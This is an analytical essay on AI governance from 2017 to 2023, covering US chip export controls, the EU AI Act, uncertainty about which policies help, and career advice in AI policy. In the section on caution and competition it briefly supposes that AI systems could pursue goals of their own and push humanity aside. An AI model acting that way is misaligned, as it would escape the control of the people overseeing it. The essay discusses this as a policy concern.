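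This was legal text, and people from the field had helped to bring it about. The fullest account is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Jason Matheny founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He, Khan and two other CSET researchers, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and, by WIRED's account, began putting their ideas into practice. Several former officials said that Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill had been central.

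Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

Khan's papers recommended controlling chipmaking equipment but continuing to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, whereas the administration's rule restricted the chips as well. According to WIRED, work on the equipment controls began as early as the presidential transition, but by 2021 some officials had decided that keeping China dependent on American supplies was no longer enough.

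Khan had also argued that allies should act together, and cited analyses suggesting that broad controls by the United States alone would send its own chip industry into decline. The White House sought Dutch and Japanese cooperation, did not get it quickly, and went ahead without it in 2022. The two countries agreed to parallel controls on equipment in January 2023. Khan was in government by the time of the 2022 rule and may have changed his mind, but nobody could have predicted the rule from his papers alone.

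The policy did not begin with CSET either. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. It also worked with the Dutch government to restrict the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch had stopped licensing for China before Khan and Flynn published. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) named Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as an architect of the 2022 controls. The CSET group probably affected the scope and timing of the controls, but the United States might well have tightened restrictions on Chinese technology without the group.

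Officials disagreed about what the rule was for. In public, the administration said it would slow China's military modernisation and reduce human rights abuses. In private, according to WIRED, some officials were thinking explicitly about artificial general intelligence, a system better than humans at every intellectual task. Others worried about automated hacking or engineered pathogens, and still others were thinking about hypersonic missiles, which had little to do with AI.

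Even the officials who expected extremely powerful AI seem to have worried largely that China might build it first, which is a different fear from losing control of it. Someone who took "avoid arms races" from Flynn's list could have supported the rule because it slowed one competitor, or opposed it because it signaled to both sides that they were in a race. The field's uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm therefore applies even to the clearest success on this list.

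Under the export controls, Nvidia kept selling China slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI models, according to CSIS (2025). The government widened the controls in October 2023 and updated them again in December 2024 and January 2025.

The second Trump administration then both tightened and loosened the controls. It blocked one of Nvidia's China-specific chips in April 2025 and later offered to license it for a share of the revenue. It has since decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips. Testimony from the Hudson Institute in June 2026 said that the administration still officially opposed letting America's most advanced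 chips go to China, but that its policy on advanced chips had become less clear.

### Official drafts in Washington and Brussels

Governments were also writing proposals. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny was a member. Its final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and included draft legislative language, so on some subjects a congressional office needed only to copy the text.

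The commission focused mainly on competition with China. It wanted more research funding, more technical staff in government and, as quoted in WIRED, "coordinated export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment with allies". It also proposed a national pool of computing power for researchers, much as Brundage and colleagues had in 2020. Congress took up some of the commission's recommendations in its annual defence bills, and a pilot of the research pool opened in 2024.

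One recommendation did deal directly with a catastrophe. The commission asked the United States to declare that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Muehlhauser had used the same danger as an example a few months earlier. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in every such decision. The commission may not have been responsible, since the military had its own reasons for wanting human control. But the request was short and specific, and the commission could make it without settling any questions about superintelligence.

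The European Commission published a complete draft law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and imposed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems for screening job applicants. It named the bodies responsible for enforcement, set fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover and gave companies two years to prepare.

Even so, important details were missing. High-risk systems had to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they met the law's requirements. A few months later, Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that there was still no accepted way to do one, and warned that companies might end up assessing themselves if governments didn't help set the standards.

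The draft EU AI Act was written to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Because it sorted systems by their use, it had no clear category for a general-purpose model that could both screen job applicants and write software. The Future of Life Institute and other groups campaigned for the law to cover developers of such models. This is probably the clearest case before 2023 of people concerned about catastrophic risk asking legislators for a specific change to a bill.

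The member states included general-purpose systems in the version they agreed in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, so European governments had taken up the question before ChatGPT made it famous. The Act that passed in 2024 places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. It is hard to say how much of the final text is due to the campaign, because ChatGPT changed the politics during the negotiations.

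### What was scarce

Policy proposals in general were not scarce by the end of 2021. They included a draft law from Brussels, legislative language from a commission in Washington and a plan for export controls that specified individual machines. Brundage's 2017 complaint of a "limited set" was fair at the time, but much less so when Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were writing.

This community was short of proposals that it was willing to endorse for its own purposes. The most detailed plans for governments were about competition with China or about familiar harms such as discrimination. People in the field who wrote about the dangers of AI itself usually addressed companies or offered only goals and questions. None of the works discussed here set out a licensing scheme for the developers of the most capable models. The nuclear declaration and the campaign over general-purpose systems are exceptions,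 and people in the field still argue about whether there were other good requests to make before 2022.

Muehlhauser's reaction to the chip research is the best evidence that more detail alone would not have solved the problem. In a 2021 post, he listed CSET's work on chip supply chains, including Khan's brief with its thresholds and lists of machines, among the research he had found most informative since 2015. But he also wrote that research had not made it much clearer which goals were robustly good to pursue.

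In 2017 Flynn thought it important not to propose concrete policy too early, but in 2020 he put his name to a proposal for export controls that would, by its own estimate, have ended China's hopes of making advanced chips for the foreseeable future. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought the controls were justified on ordinary security grounds, whatever happened with transformative AI. In that case, he could have recommended them to a government and still believed that the larger strategic questions were open.

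## Why was it hard to say which policies would help?

Khan and Flynn could estimate what export controls would do to China's chip factories, but they could not show that the controls would make advanced AI any safer. Advocates of almost any other AI policy had the same difficulty. Muehlhauser, Flynn and Karnofsky gave overlapping explanations, though some of their readers thought the problem was much easier than the three suggested.

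### Policies that might help or harm

In 2020, Muehlhauser gave faster AI progress as another example of sign uncertainty, besides regulation. Faster progress might speed up economic growth, which may make it easier for countries to cooperate because there is more to share. But it would also leave less time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI would need. If both effects are real, whether faster progress helps depends on which is larger, and neither is easy to measure.

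The doubts extended to policies that most people would consider obviously good or bad. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) reported hearing thoughtful people argue that openness, antitrust law, government regulation and publicity about the dangers of AI might be harmful. He had also heard arguments that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cyber security might be good. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive, and stressed that they were weak and that nobody held them strongly.

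Antitrust law, for example, keeps companies competing, which usually means lower prices. But if they are competing to be the first to build a dangerous system, each has a reason to skip safety tests, while a monopolist could take its time.

Even a modest chance of harm can badly weaken the case for a policy. Muehlhauser compared a $1 million grant that cannot do harm, and buys one unit of benefit for every $25,000, with one that has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 40% chance of no effect and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

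(0.4 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it buys half as much as before. If the chance of harm rises to 30%, the cost per unit doubles again to $100,000, and at 40% the grant is worth nothing on average.

Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. Such a funder can afford many grants that do nothing, because each loses only the money spent on it. A grant that backfires is worse, because its harm also offsets what the successful grants achieve. Muehlhauser described this as normal cost-benefit analysis. He highlighted it because he had more often been unsure whether a grant would do good or harm in AI governance than in some other areas, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their designers want.

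The same arithmetic helps to explain why Open Philanthropy funded research into which goals were worth pursuing. If a cheap study could identify the harmful cases in advance, the funder would make the grant only 80% of the time, spend $800,000 on average and still get 40 units. At $20,000 per unit, that is a better deal than the grant with no risk of harm. No study could do this reliably for a real policy. Muehlhauser invented the percentages to illustrate the point, and anyone assessing a licensing law would have had to guess how likely it was to backfire and how badly.

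Even after officials had acted, they might not find out whether their policies had helped. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagined a senior policymaker who took every available step on AI, from export controls to new laws. If the measures worked, they would avert or delay a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and only a minority of the rest expected. Clark thought it would be very hard to know whether the policymaker had done good. A town can count accidents before and after it builds a pedestrian crossing, but nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that happens once or not at all.

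### Laws that outlast the reasons for them

Flynn thought that governments usually couldn't easily reverse a mistake, because early choices quickly narrow later ones. It is hard to get a legislature to pass the exact opposite of a law it has just passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Karnofsky had the same worry in 2023, and preferred that governments keep their options open rather than commit to particular regulations.

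Suppose that a law has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year for 20 years and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year, and that everyone will know after two years which it is doing.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the law now, with no possibility of repeal | (0.6 × 200) − (0.4 × 200) | 40 units |
| Pass it now and repeal it after two years if it is harmful | (0.6 × 200) − (0.4 × 20) | 112 units |
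| Wait two years and pass it only if it would help | 0.6 × 180 | 108 units |

Passing a law at once is slightly better than waiting if the law can easily be repealed, but much worse if it can't be repealed at all. Flynn believed that policies were hard to reverse, and advised waiting until the overall strategic picture was clear.

The advice to wait depends on someone eventually learning whether the law would help. If nobody ever does, waiting achieves nothing, and even the irreversible law is a better bet at 40 units. Four years after Flynn's essay, Muehlhauser wasn't sure that the field had much more clarity than it had a few years before.

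One reader of Flynn's essay thought governments should sometimes act early, even at the risk of being wrong, if they could undo the damage. They would learn from the mistake, which might do more harm if they made it later. The reader admitted that people may not know in advance which actions are reversible, and suggested research into how early policies constrain later ones. Waiting also has drawbacks, since other people keep making policy in the meantime.

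Jack Clark called in 2021 for governments to monitor AI, and over time he became more worried about irreversible policies. In *Import AI 377*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, he said he was often openly confused or unsure about policy, partly in reaction to other people's overconfident claims.

Clark was working at OpenAI in 2019 when it developed GPT-2, a language model that could write unusually coherent text. OpenAI warned that people might use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released only part of the technology at first.

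By Clark's account, all of these things happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. OpenAI had not listed what was probably the most disruptive use, churning out low-quality text to make money. Clark concluded that people like him had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms.

Clark suspected that OpenAI's cautious release, which was intended to limit access to the technology, had helped to spread it. In his view, other developers saw OpenAI departing from the norm of openness and built and released similar models partly to prove it wrong. He thought there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model.

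The experience made him wary of using forecasts to justify new government powers. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, meaning that a government keeps whatever power it is given and can only gain more. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or to make it harder to release large open-source models. He preferred to advocate a couple of ideas that would be good in every future, and he was still confident about government monitoring.

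Clark put this too strongly when he guaranteed that nobody would be able to take such powers back. Governments sometimes relax their controls, as the United States did when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and later decided to allow some of the more powerful ones. But the Commerce Department kept its power to refuse licences, so Clark could reply that the government had only changed how it used the power. Clark also had a commercial interest in the question, because he worked for Anthropic, which a licensing law would probably have covered. He conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if AI continued to improve as he expected.

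### Caution and competition

People who took the risks equally seriously could still want opposite policies. Karnofsky explained why in a 2021 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, by describing two ways of looking at the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

The "caution" frame is mainly concerned with how the world gets to advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the worst outcome was AI systems with goals of their own pushing humanity aside. The next worst was rival countries with extremely advanced technology trying to outgrow or fight one another. Haste makes both more likely. Someone who thinks this way may want to build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference that aims to reduce the risk of war. They may also want governments and investors to put less money into AI research, and laboratories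 to think harder before they publish results or build larger systems.

In the "competition" frame, it matters more who develops advanced AI first. A country that develops AI that can automate scientific research might be able to make many of the most important decisions about what happens next. People who would prefer that this country not be authoritarian may want more investment in AI in countries they trust, and may want to speed up particular laboratories they expect to make wise decisions.

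If a government were deciding how much to spend on making AI more capable, a cautious adviser would recommend cutting the budget, and one worried about foreign rivals would recommend increasing it. A compromise would not satisfy both, because the cautious adviser would oppose any increase. They would probably disagree about China too, since people focused on competition often favour adversarial foreign relations and people focused on caution often favour cooperative ones.

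Many people, including Karnofsky, took both frames seriously, and he was quite uncertain which mattered more. Even choosing one might not settle which policy to support. For example, a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has a large enough lead to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

Karnofsky feared that most people would put too much weight on competition, because it is easier to get excited about good people beating bad people than about avoiding an accident that hurts everyone, and because work that speeds up AI is often lucrative. He also expected people to be overconfident about who the good people were. In 2023 he added that governments were already far too concerned with beating other countries. On that view, even telling a government how powerful AI might become was risky, because the government might try to build it faster.

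### Disagreement about the technology

Karnofsky hoped that progress on several open questions would make it easier to weigh caution against competition. One of the most important was how hard alignment would be, meaning the technical problem of building AI systems that don't pursue harmful goals of their own. People who expected alignment to be extremely hard tended to favour caution, while those who thought it would be easy, or that the worry was confused, were often more interested in competition because they expected that whoever built advanced AI first could use it effectively.

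Specialists disagreed about how large the risk from AI was. The Cold Takes essay cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents thought there was less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell throughout the range between. People at the two extremes could agree about what every provision of a licensing bill would do and still have good reason to vote differently.

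Officials who asked experts in later years didn't get clear answers either. In Clark's sketch of a policymaker's life in 2025, some experts say current AI is mostly hype. Others say it is very important and governments should avoid regulating it, and a third group thinks it is likely to kill everyone.

Karnofsky also wanted to know whether transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years or much later, whether it would come suddenly, and whether companies or governments would build it. Each answer affects what a licensing law would do. If transformative AI were three years away, a new licensing agency might barely finish hiring staff in time. If it were fifty years away, the agency might spend decades enforcing rules written for obsolete technology. And if the most dangerous system came from a secret military project, the agency would have to license another part of its own government.

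Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, wanted a good classification of the ways AI might develop, but researchers were far from having one in 2017. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each described a different path for AI but had found it hard to explain to one another exactly what they meant, partly because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (an AI making itself more capable) were still very vague.

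Garfinkel also asked how near-term issues such as autonomous weapons related to the problems that human-level AI might cause. If nobody could separate the two, a law about drones might also turn out to be an early decision about much more powerful systems.

Falling training costs were another problem for anyone drafting a law. Clark roughly estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, a 200-fold drop. He doubted that anyone could control a technology whose price fell so quickly.

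Suppose a law required a licence for any training run that cost more than $10 million. If costs fell at the same rate as for GPT-2, a developer could reproduce a $10 million model five years later for $50,000 and would not need a licence. A limit on the amount of computing would work better as chips got cheaper, because the price of chips doesn't change how much computing a run uses. But better algorithms need less computing to produce the same ability, so developers could eventually stay below that limit too. Anyone setting the limit therefore needed to forecast how quickly algorithms would improve, or have a legal way to keep changing it.

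### Why researchers avoided legal detail

Uncertainty about goals only partly explains why so few researchers wrote detailed proposals. In a 2023 online discussion of the field's policy work, one participant suggested several other reasons, most of them related to researchers' habits.

The simplest reason was that the work is very difficult, and an academic-style paper makes it easier to avoid the difficulty by being vague. An author can decline to recommend anything, or recommend something and then mention several considerations that might change the conclusion. People drafting a bill have much less room to do this, because they have to specify what will happen even when they are not sure.

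Many researchers also found the questions dull. Someone who came to the field to think about the future of humanity may not want to spend months deciding which agency should run a reporting scheme. The participant thought that online forums and academic research attracted people who liked a particular kind of thinking and writing, very different from legislative work, and then rewarded them for doing more of it.

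The participant also said that a flawed bill can do more damage than a flawed paper, so people in the field had some reason to discourage newcomers from writing bills. But discouraging everybody would mean losing capable people who might have written good ones. The participant's impression was that the community had been too discouraging, though they thought reasonable people could disagree.

These are one person's impressions, without any cases or figures, but they fit much of what had happened. Flynn had described a wide consensus against proposing concrete policies too early, and the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had deliberately avoided highly specific proposals.

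Habits may also explain gaps that can't be explained by uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. Few people in the field thought government funding for safety research, one of Flynn's robust recommendations, would be harmful. But a government that accepted the recommendation would still have had to choose a budget, an agency and a definition of safety research, none of which were in Flynn's list.

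Khan's work on chip-making equipment shows that researchers could supply this sort of detail. Khan wrote for readers who would have to decide which machines to control. Flynn's proposals became far more specific after he joined Khan at CSET, and the change of employer and audience may have mattered as much as what he had learned.

### Was the work too hard, or had too few people tried?

The reader who challenged Muehlhauser in 2021 thought the question seemed hard because the field had neglected it. The reader had helped governments make long-term decisions and knew how planners approached similar problems in areas like forestry and technology policy. Such planners list plausible goals, describe possible futures and work out which assumptions each plan depends on. They may also run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. The reader had seen impressive forecasting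 from longtermists but very little of this kind of planning.

The reader's goal of preparing decision-makers led to some specific requests. Armed forces should have clear lines of responsibility for buying AI software, and any regulation should be led by experts and based on outcomes. The reader expected longtermists who looked into these requests to agree with them.

Muehlhauser replied that earlier, private attempts had usually failed to change sceptics' minds about the goals or about how the world worked. He had tried this research himself and thought it was very hard to produce something likely to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on. The reader was still surprised by the lack of progress and wanted to see more of the work in public.

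The reader's conversations with research organisations were good evidence that the work was neglected, and Muehlhauser largely agreed. The evidence that the work was easy is much weaker. Anybody can pick a goal that seems sensible, but Muehlhauser wanted reasons that would persuade people with different views of AI. The reader expected agreement but did not get it, even on making governments better informed. The suggestions about military procurement and expert-led regulation also don't settle whether faster AI progress would be good or bad.

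However, some critics of making governments better informed thought it would be unimportant rather than harmful. By Muehlhauser's own arithmetic, this is the less serious kind of failure. Requests to inform governments may therefore have been modest and fairly safe to make, without solving the problem that worried Muehlhauser.

Muehlhauser had seen work that the reader had not, and several failed attempts by informed people are a good reason to think a problem is hard. But outsiders can't tell how many attempts there were or what methods people used. Muehlhauser did not say whether anyone had tried the scenario planning and tabletop exercises that the reader recommended, so the failures he described are not strong evidence against those methods. A correct analysis can also fail to convince veterans who have already made up their minds. Private work also gets less criticism from people outside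 the group, including officials who might quickly notice an unrealistic assumption.

In 2017, a commenter on Flynn's essay who had experience of the medical establishment guessed that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are just as complicated, so the commenter wanted people to spend time working in or with them. By 2021, Muehlhauser was also advising most people who wanted to do this research to get experience in government or a leading AI laboratory first, and ideally both.

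The work could easily have been both hard and neglected, since people tend to avoid problems on which others have failed. Open Philanthropy later paid for a list of possible goals, one of the things the reader had asked for, when it commissioned the survey by Rethink Priorities. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement about safety practices at AI laboratories, which suggests that the field could reach a consensus when the question was narrow enough. Experts can agree that a company should test a model for dangerous abilities without first deciding whether AI progress should be faster or slower.

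## What were people in government supposed to push for?

Someone who shared these worries and worked for the US government between 2019 and 2022 had to form views without waiting for the field's veterans to agree, because bills, budgets and draft memos kept arriving and colleagues expected their opinion.

Open Philanthropy had no list of goals to give such a person. The nearest equivalent is a short set of suggestions to governments that Karnofsky published in February 2023. It came too late to guide anyone in those years, but a congressional aide could have put together much the same list in 2020, because few of its ideas were new. Flynn, for example, had recommended funding safety research in 2017, and a reader had urged Muehlhauser in 2021 to support better-informed decision-makers.

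| Karnofsky's suggestion | Who should act | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid premature action | Governments in general | Hold back, especially from increasing research that makes AI more capable |
| Build up staff and expertise | Governments in general | Educate existing staff and hire people who already understand the risks |
| Keep terrible people out of power | Voters | Vote for someone else |
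| Gather intelligence on AI abroad | Any given government | Spend money on finding out what other countries' systems can do |
| Fund alignment research | The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Pay for it from their research budgets |
| Keep options open for monitoring and regulation | Not specified | Not specified |
| Build relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations | Not specified | Get to know them before a crisis |
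| Improve information security | Governments in general | Encourage investment in it, and help AI companies with it or even enforce it |

Only the suggestion about alignment research names particular agencies. The security suggestion comes closest to regulation, but does not specify which companies it would cover or what protection they would need. None of the eight suggestions includes a budget, a deadline or a legal basis, so none is a concrete proposal.

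Even an aide with a perfect list of policy proposals would have spent most of the day on other work. In a House member's personal office, one person may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology, and a junior legislative aide can spend half to three-quarters of the time answering constituents. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* (2021), a set of notes from talks by about a dozen policy professionals, describes days full of meetings and emails. The speakers broadly agreed that most of their work would have turned out much the same without them. Occasionally, though, they found or created an opportunity to do something extremely valuable. An aide therefore needed to know what to push for before such an opportunity came.

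### Stopping bad measures

The most modest answer was to prevent harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), federal employees report that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things, and more often thought they had done good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. 80,000 Hours expected people in AI policy to have the same experience. It also conceded that someone who gained influence might not know how to use it, except perhaps to prevent "obviously bad things from happening".

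80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023, so these remarks may not date from 2019. They could still well be that old, since 80,000 Hours interviewed three federal employees, three congressional staffers and three senior officials for the original version.

Day to day, this job involves reading drafts from other offices, asking what a clause would do, and writing objections. Officials need to know enough to recognise a bad proposal, but they don't need one of their own, so the job suited people who had been told, in effect, that nobody knew what a good proposal looked like.

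The difficulty was that few AI measures were obviously bad. Karnofsky's example was a government push to make AI more capable. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended such a push, with $40 billion of federal spending on AI research and development, according to *Is Eric Schmidt funding AI capabilities research by the US*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The post quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who saw a dramatic increase in investment in the government's AI capacity and "not much in limiting its harmful use".

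Congress had authorised $4.8 billion for AI at the NSF over five years. The NSF estimated that it had spent $510 million on AI in 2020, so the full amount would have nearly doubled its annual spending. But authorising money only permits an agency to spend it. The appropriations committees decide each year how much the agency gets, which can be less than Congress authorised.

The split between caution and competition applied here too, and even a cautious appropriations aide might have wanted the full amount, hoping some of it would go to safety research.

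Aides who got a clause removed could see that it was gone, but it was much harder to know whether it would have survived without their efforts, or whether it would have done any damage. 80,000 Hours had not been able to vet the success stories it heard from officials, and stories about preventing harm are harder to vet than most.

### Informing officials and hiring better ones

Karnofsky had the impression that relatively few people in government were seriously considering the largest risks from AI while weighing both caution and competition. He wanted governments to educate their staff and to fill key posts with people who were already knowledgeable and thoughtful.

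There was demand for the education. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a 2019 podcast from 80,000 Hours, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said that political staffers in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI. He spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He found that officials thought four or five years ahead but rarely heard a coherent account of where the technology might be by then. He also thought the AI community talked too little to armed forces, which might otherwise build autonomous drone swarms without the safety features researchers would want. He recognised that such conversations could leak dangerous information.

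Someone in government could do similar work by writing a two-page briefing, inviting a researcher to speak or raising a neglected risk in a meeting. A more senior person could also choose whom to hire. One speaker in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, who held a high position in the executive branch, counted hiring among the most important parts of the job. The notes compare a crisis to drawing names from an urn, because nobody knows which officials will be in the room, so it helps if more of them have good judgement.

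Making government "generically smarter about AI policy" was probably the easiest answer to act on, though Muehlhauser had found no consensus even on that. The reader he was answering replied that officials also need good incentives and the freedom to act.

An official could count briefings and new recruits, and notice whether colleagues asked better questions, but couldn't tell from these whether the government would make better decisions years later or just join the race that Karnofsky feared.

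Newcomers themselves had a lot to learn. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) argued for a new subfield to study how governments make policy and what this means for AI governance. More and more researchers were already studying which policies states should adopt, but even an excellent policy is of little use to an official whose agency lacks the power to carry it out.

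### Paying for safety research

The suggestion about research came closest to something an aide could put in a bill. Karnofsky wanted agencies such as the NSF and DARPA to fund alignment research, ideally on the most crucial problems. The two agencies together spent more than $10 billion a year, so one per cent of their spending would have been more than $100 million, a large sum for such a small field.

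The route through Congress was fairly clear, but slow. To direct NSF money towards alignment, an aide would have started with the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee, which authorise the agency's programmes. The science appropriations subcommittees would then have had to provide the money. DARPA is part of the Defense Department, so a request for its money would have gone through the Armed Services committees and the defence appropriators.

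The request also had to be specific. According to *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, busy officials could use a recommendation to spend a stated sum on particular things under stated criteria, but not one to fund something broad. The argument had to suit the agency too. An aide seeking money for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, would stress its use against biased algorithms when talking to the NSF and its use in making systems reliable when talking to DARPA.

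Some people could act without a new law. 80,000 Hours notes that programme managers at DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies often control research projects worth more than $10 million a year. A manager who understood alignment could write a call for proposals and choose among the applicants. Of all the jobs discussed here, this one let people act most directly on their beliefs.

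Success was also measurable, up to a point. The budget would show how much funding there was, and published papers would show what research it had paid for. But a university could relabel ordinary work on reliable software as AI safety, and a committee aide would probably not notice. Somebody still had to decide which problems were crucial, a technical question on which specialists disagreed.

### Finding out what other countries can do

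Karnofsky's top suggestion, apart from the general ones about caution, staff and voting, was intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. A government would need to know whether another country was close to deploying a dangerous system, in part so that it did not start a "premature and paranoid" race if none was.

The United States has about 17 intelligence agencies, and Karnofsky did not say which of them should do the work. An analyst at one of them might have tracked foreign research papers and chip purchases, then estimated how far ahead or behind a laboratory was. An aide to one of the congressional intelligence committees could have asked the agencies how many people they had working on the subject. Most other officials could do little more than read the results, if they had clearance.

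A think tank did something similar without using secret information. People in Washington often said that China was far outspending the United States on AI. According to *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, the think tank doubted this, researched it and published a better estimate, after which the claim stopped being a talking point. This is a rare case where the effect of the work was visible, although the account is brief and anonymous.

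The correction presumably weakened one argument for racing, but publishing the research might have strengthened that argument if it had confirmed the claim. Better intelligence makes a government's beliefs more accurate, and an analyst can check old estimates against later events, but the analyst doesn't control how ministers or presidents use the intelligence.

### Keeping options open

The advice to keep options open for monitoring and regulation is the vaguest of the five answers. An aide following it might have asked for a review date in a bill, or objected to a clause that would stop an agency from regulating AI later. 80,000 Hours thought that some of the most valuable work in AI policy might be spotting such problems early, because it is often too late once they are obvious to everyone.

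The advice also affects where in government a person should try to get things done. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* gives the durability of legislation as a reason to work in Congress, since the next administration can't easily undo a law. That is an advantage for someone who knows what the law should contain. Someone following Karnofsky might have preferred a pilot project or an executive order because a later president could cancel it.

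Two officials could also follow the advice and push for opposite policies. One might want to give the government legal power to ask companies about their largest training runs early and leave it unused, because without it the government might be unable to act in an emergency. Another, who believed as Clark later did that governments never give up powers, would see creating the power as the irreversible step. Neither could find out who was right until a government tried to use the power, perhaps decades later.

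### The person who left

Officials expected much of the detail to come from outside government. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* explains that powerful people are usually far too busy to turn a vague proposal into policy, so researchers and advocates should bring them "shovel-ready" recommendations that those officials have the authority to carry out. In AI governance, many of the researchers who might have written such recommendations thought it was too early to do so.

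At least one person may have given up as a result. In the 2023 online discussion of the field's policy work, a participant mentioned someone from AI safety who had been on a good track to gain influence in the US government but left to do research. According to the participant, the person left because the AI governance community did not really have anything for the federal government to do, so there was no way to use the influence.

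This is one secondhand, anonymous case. The participant called it anecdotal, wrote "I think I know one" such person, and gave no date, job or agency. The participant had not worked in AI governance in earlier years and asked other readers for counterevidence, such as good collections of policy requests from before 2022. People also leave government because of the pay or hours, or because they prefer research.

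First-hand accounts from the period are hard to find, and the best of them are more positive. One speaker in the 2021 talks had spent several years in the executive branch and counted about six moments that would each have easily justified their career. Another had been there less than a year and didn't think they had achieved much directly. A third had very plausibly secured billions of dollars for an important cause within a few months. The talks covered several causes, including pandemics and animal welfare, and the notes don't link any of these successes to AI. The note-taker removed identifying details, warned that some things might be misheard, and acknowledged hearing disproportionately from people who had done well.

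Accounts from inside AI policy were still unusual in October 2023. That month, 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* called its interview with someone who had worked at the White House a "rare chance".

The officials who took CSET's ideas on export controls into the Biden administration are the clearest counterexample to the case of the person who left. They could draw on existing law and a familiar national security argument, whereas someone who wanted the government to guard against losing control of AI had neither.

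By 2024, at least one senator thought the newcomers had too much of an agenda. The Washington Examiner reported that Ted Cruz had written to federal agencies about AI fellows the administration had brought in from outside organisations, and had raised concerns that they were shaping policy to benefit those organisations' funders.

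## How did the shortage shape career advice, and did the advice follow?

Between 2017 and 2021, people who could not say which AI policies to promote still gave newcomers fairly detailed career advice. Most of it was to do research or get a job that might matter later. Only Brundage came close to telling newcomers to write proposals, though a shortage of proposals might seem to call for that advice. Some of what the others recommended would have made sense even in a field with plenty of proposals.

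### The advice from 2017 to 2021

Brundage's guide, published on 7 June 2017, advised people with research experience to consider working on the open questions and on feasible solutions, because there were so few good proposals to advocate. He also argued for starting soon, because a solution could take a long time to put into practice and some questions were easier to deal with before people had fixed views or interests to protect.

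Brundage had different advice for the practitioners who would carry policies out. He told them to build career capital, move gradually into higher and more relevant posts, and watch for political changes that favoured one agency over another, because nobody knew yet where the best place to implement AI policy would be. Even with a finished licensing bill, supporters would have had to guess whether the Commerce Department or the Energy Department would run the scheme.

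Three months later, Flynn gave different advice to a small group of readers and a much larger one. He asked anyone with a record of disentanglement research to contact FHI, even if they were reluctant to leave their current work. He also wanted specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international law and forecasting. He told everyone else to do well at university, take relevant internships and keep in touch with other effective altruists. He also told them to aim for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, even if the odds of getting one were poor.

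Flynn compared these people to carpenters who can't frame a house until someone has finished the foundation. He thought that once the research was done, there might be very little time to act, and many people would have to mobilise at once. Anyone who started a government career only then would be too late.

Operations work was an exception, because people could be useful in it immediately. FHI needed to fill four such jobs within a few months. Flynn had entered the field through operations, flying from the United States at four days' notice to take a three-week contract as an office manager.

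80,000 Hours gave similar advice in a 2021 career review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. It said people should spend their first few years learning about the issues and government, meeting others in the field and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It reasoned that AI policy is complicated and easy to make worse by accident.

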